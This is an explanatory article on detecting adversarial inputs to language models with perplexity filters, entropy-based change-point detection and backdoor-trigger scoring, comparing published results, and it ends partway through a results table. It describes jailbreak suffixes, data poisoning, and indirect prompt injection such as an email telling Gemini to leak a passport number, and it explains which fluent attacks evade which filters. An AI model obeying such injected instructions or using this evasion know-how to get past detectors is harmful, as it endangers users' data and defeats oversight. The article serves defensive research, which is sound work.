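# Detecting adversarial inputs from a model's output probabilities, compared with perplexity filters

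## What the detector has to find and which probabilities it can read

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has designed to make a neural network behave as the attacker wants. It can be a photograph, a question typed into a chatbot, or a web page that an AI system opens during a task. A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Perplexity filters and output-probability detectors both compute this score from probabilities. A perplexity filter measures how improbable the input text is, while an output-probability detector measures how far the model's own predictions have moved from some reference. One can therefore flag an input that the other lets through.

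### Four kinds of adversarial input

Historically, most attacks targeted classifiers, networks that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph as a cat. An attacker shifts the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the label becomes "dog". *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states the condition formally: the altered input $x'$ must stay close to the original $x$ under some distance measure $d(x, x')$. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild et al., 2023) notes that attacks on text classifiers developed alongside those on images. In text, the small change might be one swapped word in a film review.

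A jailbreak is an attack that makes a language model produce output its developer has restricted. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Suppose a cooking assistant has instructions to discuss only food, and it refuses when a user asks for a joke about football. The user repeats the request with twenty tokens of apparent gibberish on the end, and the assistant tells the joke. Those tokens are an adversarial suffix, a string that software has optimised to make the model comply. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) defines an attacked message as an ordinary request followed by a suffix that starts at a particular token, so a detector has to find where the suffix starts as well as decide whether there is one.

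Many jailbreaks have no suffix. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token-level attacks, which optimise one part of the input, from prompt-level attacks, which rewrite the whole request, for example as role play or persuasion. People can usually read and understand a prompt-level attack, so there is no gibberish to look for. There is also no correct label to compare with the answer. According to *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a jailbreak aims for an output that breaches safety guidelines, which may be perfectly accurate, rather than the erroneous output sought in an attack on a classifier.

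A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training, and the trigger is the input pattern that sets it off. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave one model a backdoor that switches its writing from English to German after a trigger phrase. In their main experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models write gibberish after a trigger, at every size they trained from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In images, the trigger can be as simple as a square of white pixels, an example from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Because the attacker has already altered the model during training,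 the input itself may contain very little evidence of the attack.

Indirect prompt injection hides an instruction in material, such as an email or a web page, that an AI agent reads. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it browse, send messages or run code. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports a harmless example from a Google scan, a page with the instruction "Tweet like a bird". *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weakness to applications that combine the developer's instructions and third-party data in one stretch of natural language, with no reliable boundary between them. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the attacker is a third party and the victim is often the person using the agent. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*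 (2026) treats jailbreaking as a possible subclass or goal of prompt injection, so two test sets with different names may contain similar attacks.

Injections are also hard to identify by wording alone, because an article that quotes an injection contains the same words as a page that deploys one. Khodayari and colleagues searched web pages and server responses for phrases typical of injections and got 31,206 matches. After manual review, they confirmed 15,387 as instructions to a machine. The rest included tutorials and source-code examples. Google had the same problem, with many matches in research papers and security articles about prompt injection.

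### From logits to perplexity and entropy

At each position in a text, a language model computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary $V$. The softmax function turns the logits $l_v$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{e^{l_v}}{\sum_{u \in V} e^{l_u}}$$

$x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. A classifier does the same calculation once per input, over its classes.

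A language model produces such a distribution while it processes the prompt as well as while it writes the answer. In the prompt, the next token is already there, and one can look up the probability that the model had given it. Minus the logarithm of that probability is the token's negative log-likelihood (NLL):

$$\mathrm{NLL}_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A token that the model expected has an NLL near zero, and a surprising one has a high NLL. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean NLL over the $n$ tokens of a text:

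$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{NLL}_t\right)$$

If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their NLLs in natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. The mean NLL is 1.04, and the perplexity, which is the exponential of the mean, is 2.83. This is the same perplexity as if the model had chosen among 2.83 equally likely tokens at every step. Anyone copying a threshold from a paper should check which quantity it applies to, because Jain et al. and Candogan et al. both describe perplexity as the average NLL, without the exponential. Both quantities rank texts in the same order, but a threshold of 5 on the mean NLL corresponds to a perplexity of about 148.

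Next-token entropy measures how spread out the prediction is, whichever token then occurs:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The top-1 probability, or confidence, is the largest probability in the distribution, $\max_v p(v \mid x_{<t})$. The table below gives all three quantities for a confident prediction and an uncertain one.

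| Model's probabilities for tokens A, B, C | Token that occurs | NLL | Entropy | Top-1 probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | A | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | C | 3.91 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | A | 0.92 | 1.09 | 0.4 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | C | 1.20 | 1.09 | 0.4 |

NLL depends on which token occurs, whereas entropy is the average NLL of tokens drawn from the model's own distribution. The two therefore tend to rise and fall together on ordinary text, but an attacker who chooses the tokens can make them diverge. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.3 and spreads the remaining 0.7 evenly over 700 others. The entropy is high, about 5.2 nats, but if the text continues with the favoured token, its NLL is only 1.2. A whole passage of such steps would have a perplexity of 3.3 and read as fluent prose, even though the entropy was high at every step.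 Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that attacks might concentrate where entropy is high because the attacker has more plausible tokens to choose from there without losing fluency.

### Scoring the input or measuring a shift in the output

A perplexity filter needs the text, a language model to score it and a threshold, but it doesn't use the attacked model's output. An output probability shift is the difference between the model's output distribution on the tested input and a reference, and the choice of reference largely determines what the detector can catch. A flat distribution alone doesn't show that an input is adversarial, since an honest user's open-ended question also produces one.

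The easiest reference to obtain is the model's typical behaviour on benign inputs. Candogan and colleagues compared the distribution of the first answer token for benign and attacked prompts. For benign prompts, the model usually had one or two strong candidates. Under attack, the number of strong candidates and the entropy both rose. Alshaalan and Rodrigues use the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions that precede every user message, as their reference. They compare the entropy at each user token with the entropies at the system prompt's tokens. These predictions are made while the model is still processing the prompt, so "output" here covers more than the answer. The approach is weak when benign traffic differs from the calibration data. Alshaalan and Rodrigues warn that a strong change in benign traffic could degrade their detector or force a recalibration.

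Another model can serve as the reference. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) compared poisoned models with clean ones. The poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, but when the trigger was absent, the perplexity of their answers was indistinguishable from the clean models'. To use this contrast, a defender needs a model that is free of the backdoor and otherwise similar, because any two models will differ somewhat on harmless inputs too.

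The remaining option is to alter the input and run the same model again. Souly and colleagues did this to measure the success of their gibberish backdoor. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. The trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text. This test measured the perplexity of the model's output, whereas a perplexity filter applies the same formula to the input. A defender, unlike the experimenters, doesn't know the trigger and has to delete or disturb parts of the input blindly to see whether the prediction changes, which requires at least one more run of the model.

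The choice of reference affects which attacks a detector can find. Souly and colleagues describe the gibberish attack as a collapse of the model's output distribution and the switch to German as a targeted shift. A collapse should change the entropy, but a targeted shift may not, since a model can give its next German word as high a probability as it gave the English one. For example, the distributions (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.03, 0.95) have the same entropy and the same top-1 probability, though nearly all the probability has moved from one token to another. The total variation distance between them, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.93 out of a possible 1. A detector that compares entropy with its usual range would miss this change, but one that compares the two distributions token by token would detect it.

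Output signals are attractive because an attack must change the output to succeed, but need not make the input improbable. *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) tested an injected request to skip a multiple-choice question and answer "C". The request is short, polite English, so a perplexity filter has little to detect. But if the right answer is A and the attack succeeds, the model's preference must move from A to C, and a defender can measure that shift by running the question with and without the request. Candogan and colleagues turned to the output for this reason, after several newer jailbreak methods had managed to evade the perplexity defence. One limit of this argument is a theoretical result by Tramèr, cited by Vassilev and colleagues, that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to the hard problem of classifying them robustly.

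An output detector may therefore not flag an attack that fails. Failed attacks could be common, since models in the trials by Khodayari and colleagues obeyed injections from real web pages at most 8% of the time, with the highest rate among smaller models given plain text. Missing these attacks doesn't matter if the defender only wants to stop harm, but keeping a record of attempts also requires some check on the input.

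The practical obstacle is getting the probabilities, because a shift in the output can only be measured on the model under attack, whereas any language model can score a prompt's perplexity. A company that runs its own model gets the full distributions from the same computation that produces the answer. Customers of a closed model may receive only text, which Alshaalan and Rodrigues list as a limitation of their method. Candogan and colleagues tested theirs on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with only some of the logits and still found it promising. Providers have a security reason to share less, because attackers can also exploit probabilities. Vassilev and colleagues list withholding them from users as a possible defence.

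### Measuring how well a detector works

Every detector in either family ends in a score and a threshold, and the usual measures count what happens on each side of it. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are right. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

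$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a test set has 100 attacks and 100 benign inputs, and a detector flags 80 of the attacks and 10 of the benign inputs. Its TPR is 0.80, its FPR is 0.10, its precision is 0.89 (80/90), and its F1 is 0.84.

An F1 of 0.84 on this test set is best compared with 0.67, the score of a detector that flags every input and so has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. The same baseline applies to the F1 scores of Alshaalan and Rodrigues, whose benchmark is also balanced, with 1,012 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts. Precision and F1 change with the proportion of attacks in the test data, whereas TPR and FPR do not. Candogan and colleagues compute F1 from rates instead of counts, which is equivalent to assuming equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs, regardless of the actual proportions in the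 test set.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector without fixing a threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues picked benign prompts with the same spread of perplexity as a set of fluent attacks, the AUROC of whole-prompt perplexity fell to between 0.46 and 0.51 on the six models they tried. A detector with a high AUROC may still catch few attacks at the false positive rate a service can tolerate, because the area averages over thresholds that nobody would use.

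## Screening the prompt by its perplexity

A perplexity filter is easy to build because it needs only a language model and a sample of ordinary prompts, with no examples of attacks. It works when the attack text is much less probable than ordinary text, as was true of the adversarial suffixes that prompted this research. In 2023, Zou and colleagues published GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a program that searches for tokens that make a model comply, whether or not they form words, so its suffixes usually look like gibberish.

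### Building the filter

The developer first chooses the model that will score the text. According to the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), papers on attacks typically compute perplexity with the target model, while papers on defences more often use one strong model for all prompts. Scoring with the protected model saves computation, because that model has to process the prompt anyway. A separate scorer needs an extra run, but the developer can then replace the protected model without changing the filter. In either case, a threshold set for one scorer would have to be reset for another, because two models give the same text different perplexities. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) raises this objection to perplexity from large models and instead uses an N-gram model, which estimates probabilities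 by counting short sequences of tokens.

In a chatbot, the filter scores the user's message, and in an agent, it scores the email or web page that the agent has just fetched. The average should exclude the developer's system prompt, because its ordinary tokens would lower the average and make an attack harder to detect.

The scoring model then computes the NLL of every token in one pass. The first token has nothing before it, so it has no NLL unless the builder prepends a start marker or the earlier conversation. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, got undefined values for one-word messages such as "yes" and "continue", which only make sense as replies.

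The filter then averages the NLLs, either over the whole prompt or over short windows. A windowed filter uses the highest window average as its score. Suppose a 40-token request has a mean NLL of 3 and an attacker adds a 20-token gibberish suffix with a mean NLL of 8. The overall mean is (40 × 3 + 20 × 8) / 60, or about 4.67, which gives a perplexity of about 106. A window inside the suffix has a perplexity of about 2,981. The table compares this prompt with three others, assuming that NLL is even within each part.

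| Prompt | Whole-prompt perplexity | Highest window |
|---|---|---|
| 40-token request alone, mean NLL 3 | 20 | 20 |
| The same request with 20 tokens of gibberish, mean NLL 8 | 106 | 2,981 |
| 400-token request with the same gibberish | 25 | 2,981 |
| 40-token request with a fluent 20-token suffix, mean NLL 3 | 20 | 20 |

A whole-prompt filter misses the gibberish when it accompanies the 400-token request, but a windowed filter catches it. Neither filter flags the fluent suffix, because it is as probable as the request itself.

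Window placement also affects the score. If the filter cuts the text into separate chunks of ten tokens, a ten-token suffix can fall half in one chunk and half in the next. Each chunk then has a mean NLL of 5.5 and a perplexity of only 245. Overlapping windows avoid this and add almost no computation, because the filter already has the NLL of every token and only has to average them again.

Shorter windows can detect shorter suffixes, but a single unusual word also raises their perplexity more. A name with an NLL of 12, among tokens with an NLL of 3, gives a ten-token window a perplexity of 49 and a three-token window a perplexity of 403. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* examines single tokens, using their context as well as their perplexity.

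The builder should set the threshold by scoring a large sample of benign traffic and picking a value that only a tolerable share of the prompts exceeds. If 1% of the sample scores above 600, a threshold of 600 will give an FPR of about 1% on similar traffic. For a windowed filter, the sample must contain prompts as long as the real ones, because a longer prompt has more windows, and that alone tends to raise its highest window score.

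Finally, the builder decides what happens to a flagged prompt. Refusing it is simplest, but then users whose harmless prompts are flagged by mistake get no answer. Jain and colleagues suggest passing flagged prompts to another defence, such as paraphrasing, in which a second model rewords the prompt and usually drops the suffix. In their tests on the model Vicuna-7B, paraphrasing cut the success rate of GCG suffixes from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests with no suffix. But when they paraphrased every prompt, the quality of answers to ordinary instructions fell by about 10%, and by 15% on one model. Paraphrasing only the flagged prompts would avoid this loss for most users.

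### Detection and false alarms in the 2023 tests

Jain and colleagues tested both versions of the filter on five open models with six or seven billion parameters, using 20-token GCG suffixes. The whole-prompt filter let through 1% of the attacks on one model and none on the other four. The windowed filter, with windows of ten tokens, caught every attack.

Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, before adding suffixes. By design, the filter therefore passed every plain harmful request and left the model to refuse it. Because they did not use benign traffic to set the threshold, they had no control over the false positive rate. When they ran ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval test set through the filters, the whole-prompt version blocked 6.3% on average and the windowed version 8.9%. These rates varied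 widely between scoring models. The whole-prompt filter blocked 2.7% of instructions with Falcon-Instruct as the scorer and 11.1% with Vicuna, while the windowed filter ranged from 2.5% with ChatGLM to 16.2% with Guanaco. They concluded that dropping one in ten benign requests would be untenable.

They also looked at attackers who know about the filter and favour suffixes with low perplexity. Under moderate pressure towards low perplexity, nearly all suffixes passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With more pressure the suffixes stopped working, and harmful requests succeeded less often with them than without. Ten-token suffixes did best under these conditions. They succeeded in 52% of cases, and 32% of them passed the windowed filter.

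An attacker in 2023 therefore had to give up much of the attack's effect to make it less conspicuous. Jain and colleagues attributed this to the weakness of the text optimisers of the time and warned that this might change rapidly. Their result is best read as describing the attacks of that period, since Alshaalan and Rodrigues report that fluent attacks can match the whole-prompt perplexity of benign text, although perplexity may still spike within a window of the prompt.

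A more lasting cause of false alarms is that much harmless text is improbable. Alon and Kamfonas scored about 175,000 benign prompts with GPT-2, an open language model from OpenAI. Some had perplexities ten times those of the GCG attacks. High values occurred mainly in single words and short phrases, particularly those containing code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or non-English words.

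Short prompts score high partly because the model has little context for predicting their first words, and because a surprising token is averaged over few others. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), again using GPT-2, reports a perplexity of 137 for "This film is good" and 237 for "This film is bad", but 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The same typo in a long email would barely change the whole-prompt perplexity. A windowed filter's score would still rise, because each window is scored much like a short prompt. Windowed filters therefore catch hidden suffixes but also raise more false alarms over typos and pasted web addresses.

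Code and mathematics can have high perplexity because they contain variable names, numbers and symbols that are hard to predict. Ordinary text in other languages can too, if the scorer was trained on little of it. A model trained on little Welsh, for example, will give correct Welsh a low probability, and a threshold set on English prompts may flag harmless Welsh prompts at a rate far above the overall FPR. A multilingual scorer should reduce this problem. The builder can also measure the FPR for each language and type of content, and set separate thresholds where the rates differ.

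Alon and Kamfonas dealt with short prompts by adding a second measurement, the number of tokens. A GCG prompt is fairly long, since it consists of a complete request and a suffix, whereas many of the harmless prompts with very high perplexity were very short. A prompt is therefore most suspicious if it is both improbable and long. They trained LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees into a classifier, on these two features. Their attacks consisted of 1,407 machine-made GCG prompts and 79 jailbreaks written by people. They judged the results by the $F_2$ score, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to recall:

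$$F_2 = \frac{5 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{4 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, without human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Perplexity and length (LightGBM) | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The two-feature classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set, not counting ten that still ended in the program's harmless starting string. (According to the paper's text, every missed prompt was human-written, but its results list four machine-made ones.) The recall and F2 score imply a precision above 99%, or at most a few false alarms among some 26,000 benign test prompts. This false-alarm rate is far lower than those Jain and colleagues found, though on different data.

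The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set because they resembled ordinary prompts in both perplexity and length. The good result on GCG also depends on new attacks resembling those used in training. The training and test attacks came from one program with one starting suffix, and an attacker can change the length. A short request with a short suffix would lie closer to the harmless short prompts that the classifier has learned to let through.

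### Removing or replacing words to find a backdoor trigger

A backdoor trigger may be a single word, which is too little to raise the perplexity of a long text by much. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, therefore tested each word separately by removing it. Their method protects text classifiers, for example one that labels film reviews as positive or negative. It first computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the input with GPT-2. It then deletes the first word, computes the perplexity again, puts the word back and moves on to the next. The suspicion score of word $i$ is the fall in perplexity when that word is missing:

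$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the remaining text to the classifier. In "I really love cf this 3D movie", the trigger "cf" interrupts an otherwise normal sentence, so removing it makes the sentence much more probable. Qi and colleagues used validation data to set the threshold as low as possible without hurting accuracy on normal inputs. Because ONION repairs the input instead of refusing it, a mistake deletes only a word or two of the user's text.

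Across five attacks and three datasets, ONION lowered the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and the accuracy on clean text by about one point. The success rate fell by an average of about 62 points for attacks that insert words and about 38 points for attacks that insert sentences. One would expect this difference, because the words of an inserted sentence make each other more probable, and deleting one of them leaves the rest in place.

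Qi and colleagues found that ONION removed the trigger from about three quarters of film reviews poisoned with a rare word. The attack succeeded on 18% of the reviews that lost the trigger and 100% of those that kept it. ONION also removed an average of 0.63 harmless words per clean review, mostly rare ones. In one poisoned review it deleted the word "screen" along with the trigger "mn", with essentially no effect on the label. Losing a harmless word usually makes little difference to a sentiment classifier, but it may matter when a language model has to follow an instruction exactly.

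ONION gets slower and weaker as the text gets longer. A text of $n$ words needs $n + 1$ perplexity calculations, and each calculation covers more words. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) measured an average of 1.52 seconds per input for ONION and found that it could not defend a classifier of long IMDB film reviews. This is probably because a single trigger has less effect on the perplexity of a longer text. Suppose a trigger has an NLL of 12 and all other tokens have an NLL of 3. Deleting the trigger from a ten-token text lowers the perplexity from 49 to 20, a suspicion score of 29, but in a 200-token text the score is only 0.9.

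Some backdoors have no trigger word to delete. The attacker may instead choose a sentence structure or a writing style as the trigger, so that the model misbehaves whenever a text reads like poetry, for example. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models*, designed a method that covers such cases, called NETE. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input and measures how much less probable they are than the original. The procedure has four steps:

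1. Mask about 10% of the words, in stretches of at most two, and have a second model (T5) fill the gaps with words that fit the context.
2. Repeat this $k$ times to get the copies $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_k$. Detection stopped improving at about 50 copies.
3. Compute the log-probability of the original and of every copy with a model such as GPT-2, and take the difference between the original and the average copy:

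$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(\tilde{x}_i)$$

4. Scale $d$ by the spread of the copies' log-probabilities, and flag the input if the result is at or below a threshold.

A low score is suspicious, although one figure caption in the paper states the rule in reverse. Suppose an ordinary review has a log-probability of −120 and its altered copies average −135, a difference of 15. The same review, rewritten as archaic verse, might have a log-probability of −180 and copies that average −184, a difference of only 4. Peng and colleagues explain that the styled text is already hard for the scoring model to predict, so replacing a few words doesn't lower its probability much.

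The table compares NETE with ONION and with simpler scores by their average AUROC over three datasets: news about COVID-19, offensive posts and Yelp reviews. The scoring model computes "log-probability" and "entropy" on the unaltered input.

| Trigger | Log-probability | Entropy | ONION | NETE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted rare words | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Inserted sentence | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
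| Fixed sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Formal style | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Poetic style | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

NETE performs best in every row, and its lead is largest on formal style, where the other scores perform close to chance. In 13 further tests with backdoors for large language models, its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.99. On a set of jailbreaks made by rewording requests, its AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.74 for plain log-probability.

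ONION's 0.82 on sentence-structure triggers seems to conflict with *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024), which reports that ONION performs poorly against them. This is probably because the two papers measure different things. Peng and colleagues measured whether a score can separate poisoned texts from clean ones, and automatic rewriting often produces clumsy sentences, such as "when chicago is killed , it 's the rate of chicago". ONION was originally designed to disarm the trigger by deleting single words, which doesn't undo a sentence structure.

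NETE's advantage shrinks once someone has to choose a threshold. Peng and colleagues set one from 200 texts with word triggers and applied it to the other kinds of trigger. NETE scored 0.60 for inserted sentences, 0.86 for sentence structure and 0.84 for style, averaging 0.77, compared with 0.76 for ONION. NETE also takes a lot of computation. With 50 copies, each input needs 50 rounds of gap-filling and 51 of scoring, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that long texts are a serious problem for real-time use.

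ONION and NETE both score the input, normally with an off-the-shelf model, and never use the attacked model's output. This suits a defender who has no access to that model or who wants to clean training data before a model exists. However, neither method can distinguish a trigger from harmless unusual text, because the string "cf" gets the same score whether or not the classifier has a backdoor for it.

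### The perplexity filter in Google's tests of Gemini

Perplexity filters can also screen what an agent reads. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested one at Google DeepMind. In their scenario, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email, and an instruction hidden in the email tells Gemini to send the user's passport number to the attacker. Of the three automated methods that produced the injections, Beam Search added a suffix of random tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP generated natural language.

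The filter scored only the retrieved email, the part of the prompt that an attacker controls. Shi and colleagues set the threshold on benign emails to give an FPR of 1%. They also describe a windowed version that averages the per-token values within each window and uses the most extreme window. (The paper has the filter refuse text whose log-likelihood is above the threshold. Since improbable text has a low log-likelihood, an implementation should apply the threshold to the NLL.)

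| Injection method | Text it adds | Detected, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Detected, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | Random tokens | 75% | 69% |
| Actor Critic | Natural language | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | Natural language | 0% | 0% |

The split is as clean as we would expect from the worked example. Even for random tokens, though, detection fell well short of the near-perfect rates in the tests by Jain and colleagues, who tolerated a much higher FPR and used a different attack. Detection also varied with the attack. When Shi and colleagues optimised Beam Search injections on another model, Gemma 2, and transferred them to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the filter caught 90% at an FPR of about 0.6%. Of the window sizes they tried, 20 tokens gave the best trade-off, with 81% detection at an FPR of 0.1% or less and about 90% at 0.5% to 1%. Jain and colleagues had found ten tokens best, so a builder should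 test several sizes on local data.

The filter's main attraction is how little computation it may add. Shi and colleagues note that it might add none, because the model already computes the necessary probabilities during normal operation. This holds if the protected model does the scoring and the serving software keeps the prompt tokens' probabilities, which aren't needed to write the answer. Paraphrasing, by contrast, requires another model to finish rewriting the email before Gemini can start on it.

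Shi and colleagues expect the filter to work only on attacks that people can't read as language. They also doubt that a single threshold and window size will suit every topic, since emails with code, web addresses or mathematics may have high perplexity without any attack. A filter with an FPR of 1% on their benign emails may therefore have a higher FPR on an engineer's emails.

They later repeated the test on Gemini 2.0, with the injection in a calendar entry and the threshold again set at a false positive rate of 1%, which they considered high. The best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

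## Finding the point in a prompt where the model's uncertainty rises

A fluent suffix that passes a perplexity filter may still make the model less certain about the next token. Alshaalan and Rodrigues presented CPD Online (online change-point detection) at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It tracks the next-token entropy through the user's message and raises an alarm when the entropy rises and stays high. It uses only the predictions the model makes while processing the prompt, so it can finish before the answer begins.

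### How CPD Online computes its score

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the model once over the system prompt and the user's message, and record the next-token entropy $H_t$ at every token.
2. Take the median of the system prompt's entropies, $\hat{\mu}_0$, as the normal level. Compute the normal spread from the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that level:

$$\hat{\sigma}_0 = 1.4826 \times \mathrm{median}\,|H_i^{\mathrm{sys}} - \hat{\mu}_0|$$

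3. Standardise the entropy at each user token:

$$Z_t = \frac{H_t - \hat{\mu}_0}{\hat{\sigma}_0}$$

4. Keep a running sum that starts at $W_0 = 0$ and never falls below zero:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k)$$

5. Raise an alarm at the first token where $W_t$ reaches the threshold $h$.
6. Estimate that the suffix began just after the last token at which $W_t$ was zero.

The factor 1.4826 makes the spread equal to the standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. The median and MAD are less sensitive than the mean and standard deviation to a few extreme tokens. Suppose a system prompt had five tokens, with entropies of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 9 nats. The median is 2 and the spread is 1.48, so a user token with an entropy of 4 gets a $Z$ of 1.35. With the mean and standard deviation, the value of 9 would lower that $Z$ to about 0.2.

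The constant $k$, or slack, is the amount by which $Z$ must exceed zero before the sum grows. Here is an example with $k = 0$ and $h = 4$:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Z_t$ | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| $W_t$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.4 |

The alarm comes at token 7. The sum was last zero at token 2, so the detector places the onset at token 3, one token before the larger values begin. A detector that examined one token at a time would need a very low threshold to flag any of the seven values. An isolated spike has less effect. If $Z$ jumps to 3 and the next three values are −1, −1.5 and −1, the sum goes from 3 to 2, 0.5 and 0. With $k = 0.5$, the sum in the table would have reached only 2.2 by token 7, and the alarm would come several tokens later.

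Actual thresholds are much higher than 4. For LLaMA-2-7B, the conference poster by Alshaalan and Rodrigues shows an $h$ of 43.9 with $k = 0$. If the sum starts from zero, a 20-token suffix needs an average $Z$ of about 2.2 to reach that threshold, and a ten-token suffix needs about 4.4. On the poster, the sum rises abruptly under GCG suffixes and gradually under fluent ones, so a fluent suffix has to be fairly long before the detector flags it.

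Entropy also reacts one token later than NLL. The model's prediction for the first suffix token depends only on the honest text before it, so that token affects its own NLL but not its own entropy.

E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, for industrial inspection in 1954. The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* sets $k$ to 0.5 and $h$ to 5 to detect a shift of one standard deviation, which gives a false alarm about once in 465 observations. With this $k$, the sum tends to fall by half a unit per observation before such a shift and rise by half a unit after it. These figures don't carry over to prompts because, as Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge, successive tokens depend strongly on each other and entropy is only a stand-in for the likelihood ratio that the theory assumes. The builder therefore has to find $h$ by experiment.

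Other detectors accumulate different scores in the same way. *SafeDream* (2026) adds up a risk score over the turns of a conversation, and *STAR* (2026) sums a score over a model's reasoning tokens to detect backdoors.

### Results on prompts with matched perplexity

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested CPD on 1,012 attacks, each a harmful request with an optimised suffix. The suffixes came from five programs: GCG (200 attacks), AutoDAN (200), AdvPrompter (312), BEAST (100) and AutoDAN-HGA (200). AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST are designed to produce fluent text.

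The 1,012 benign prompts came in equal numbers from TyDiQA, a collection of questions in many languages, and OpenOrca, a collection of instructions. The researchers sorted the perplexities of the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST attacks into 70 bins and drew benign prompts from each bin in the same proportions. They repeated this for each of six open chat models.

This matching guarantees that whole-prompt perplexity will fail. The AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51 for whole-prompt perplexity shows that the matching worked, but it doesn't measure how a perplexity filter would perform on a service's own traffic. Windowed perplexity can still work on this benchmark because it responds to local peaks.

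The table compares CPD at $k = 0$ with the windowed filter that had the highest F1 on each model, out of windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens. The scores come from five-fold cross-validation, with each detector's threshold tuned for F1 on four folds and tested on the fifth.

| Model | Best window | Windowed F1 | CPD F1 | Windowed AUROC | CPD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 15 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
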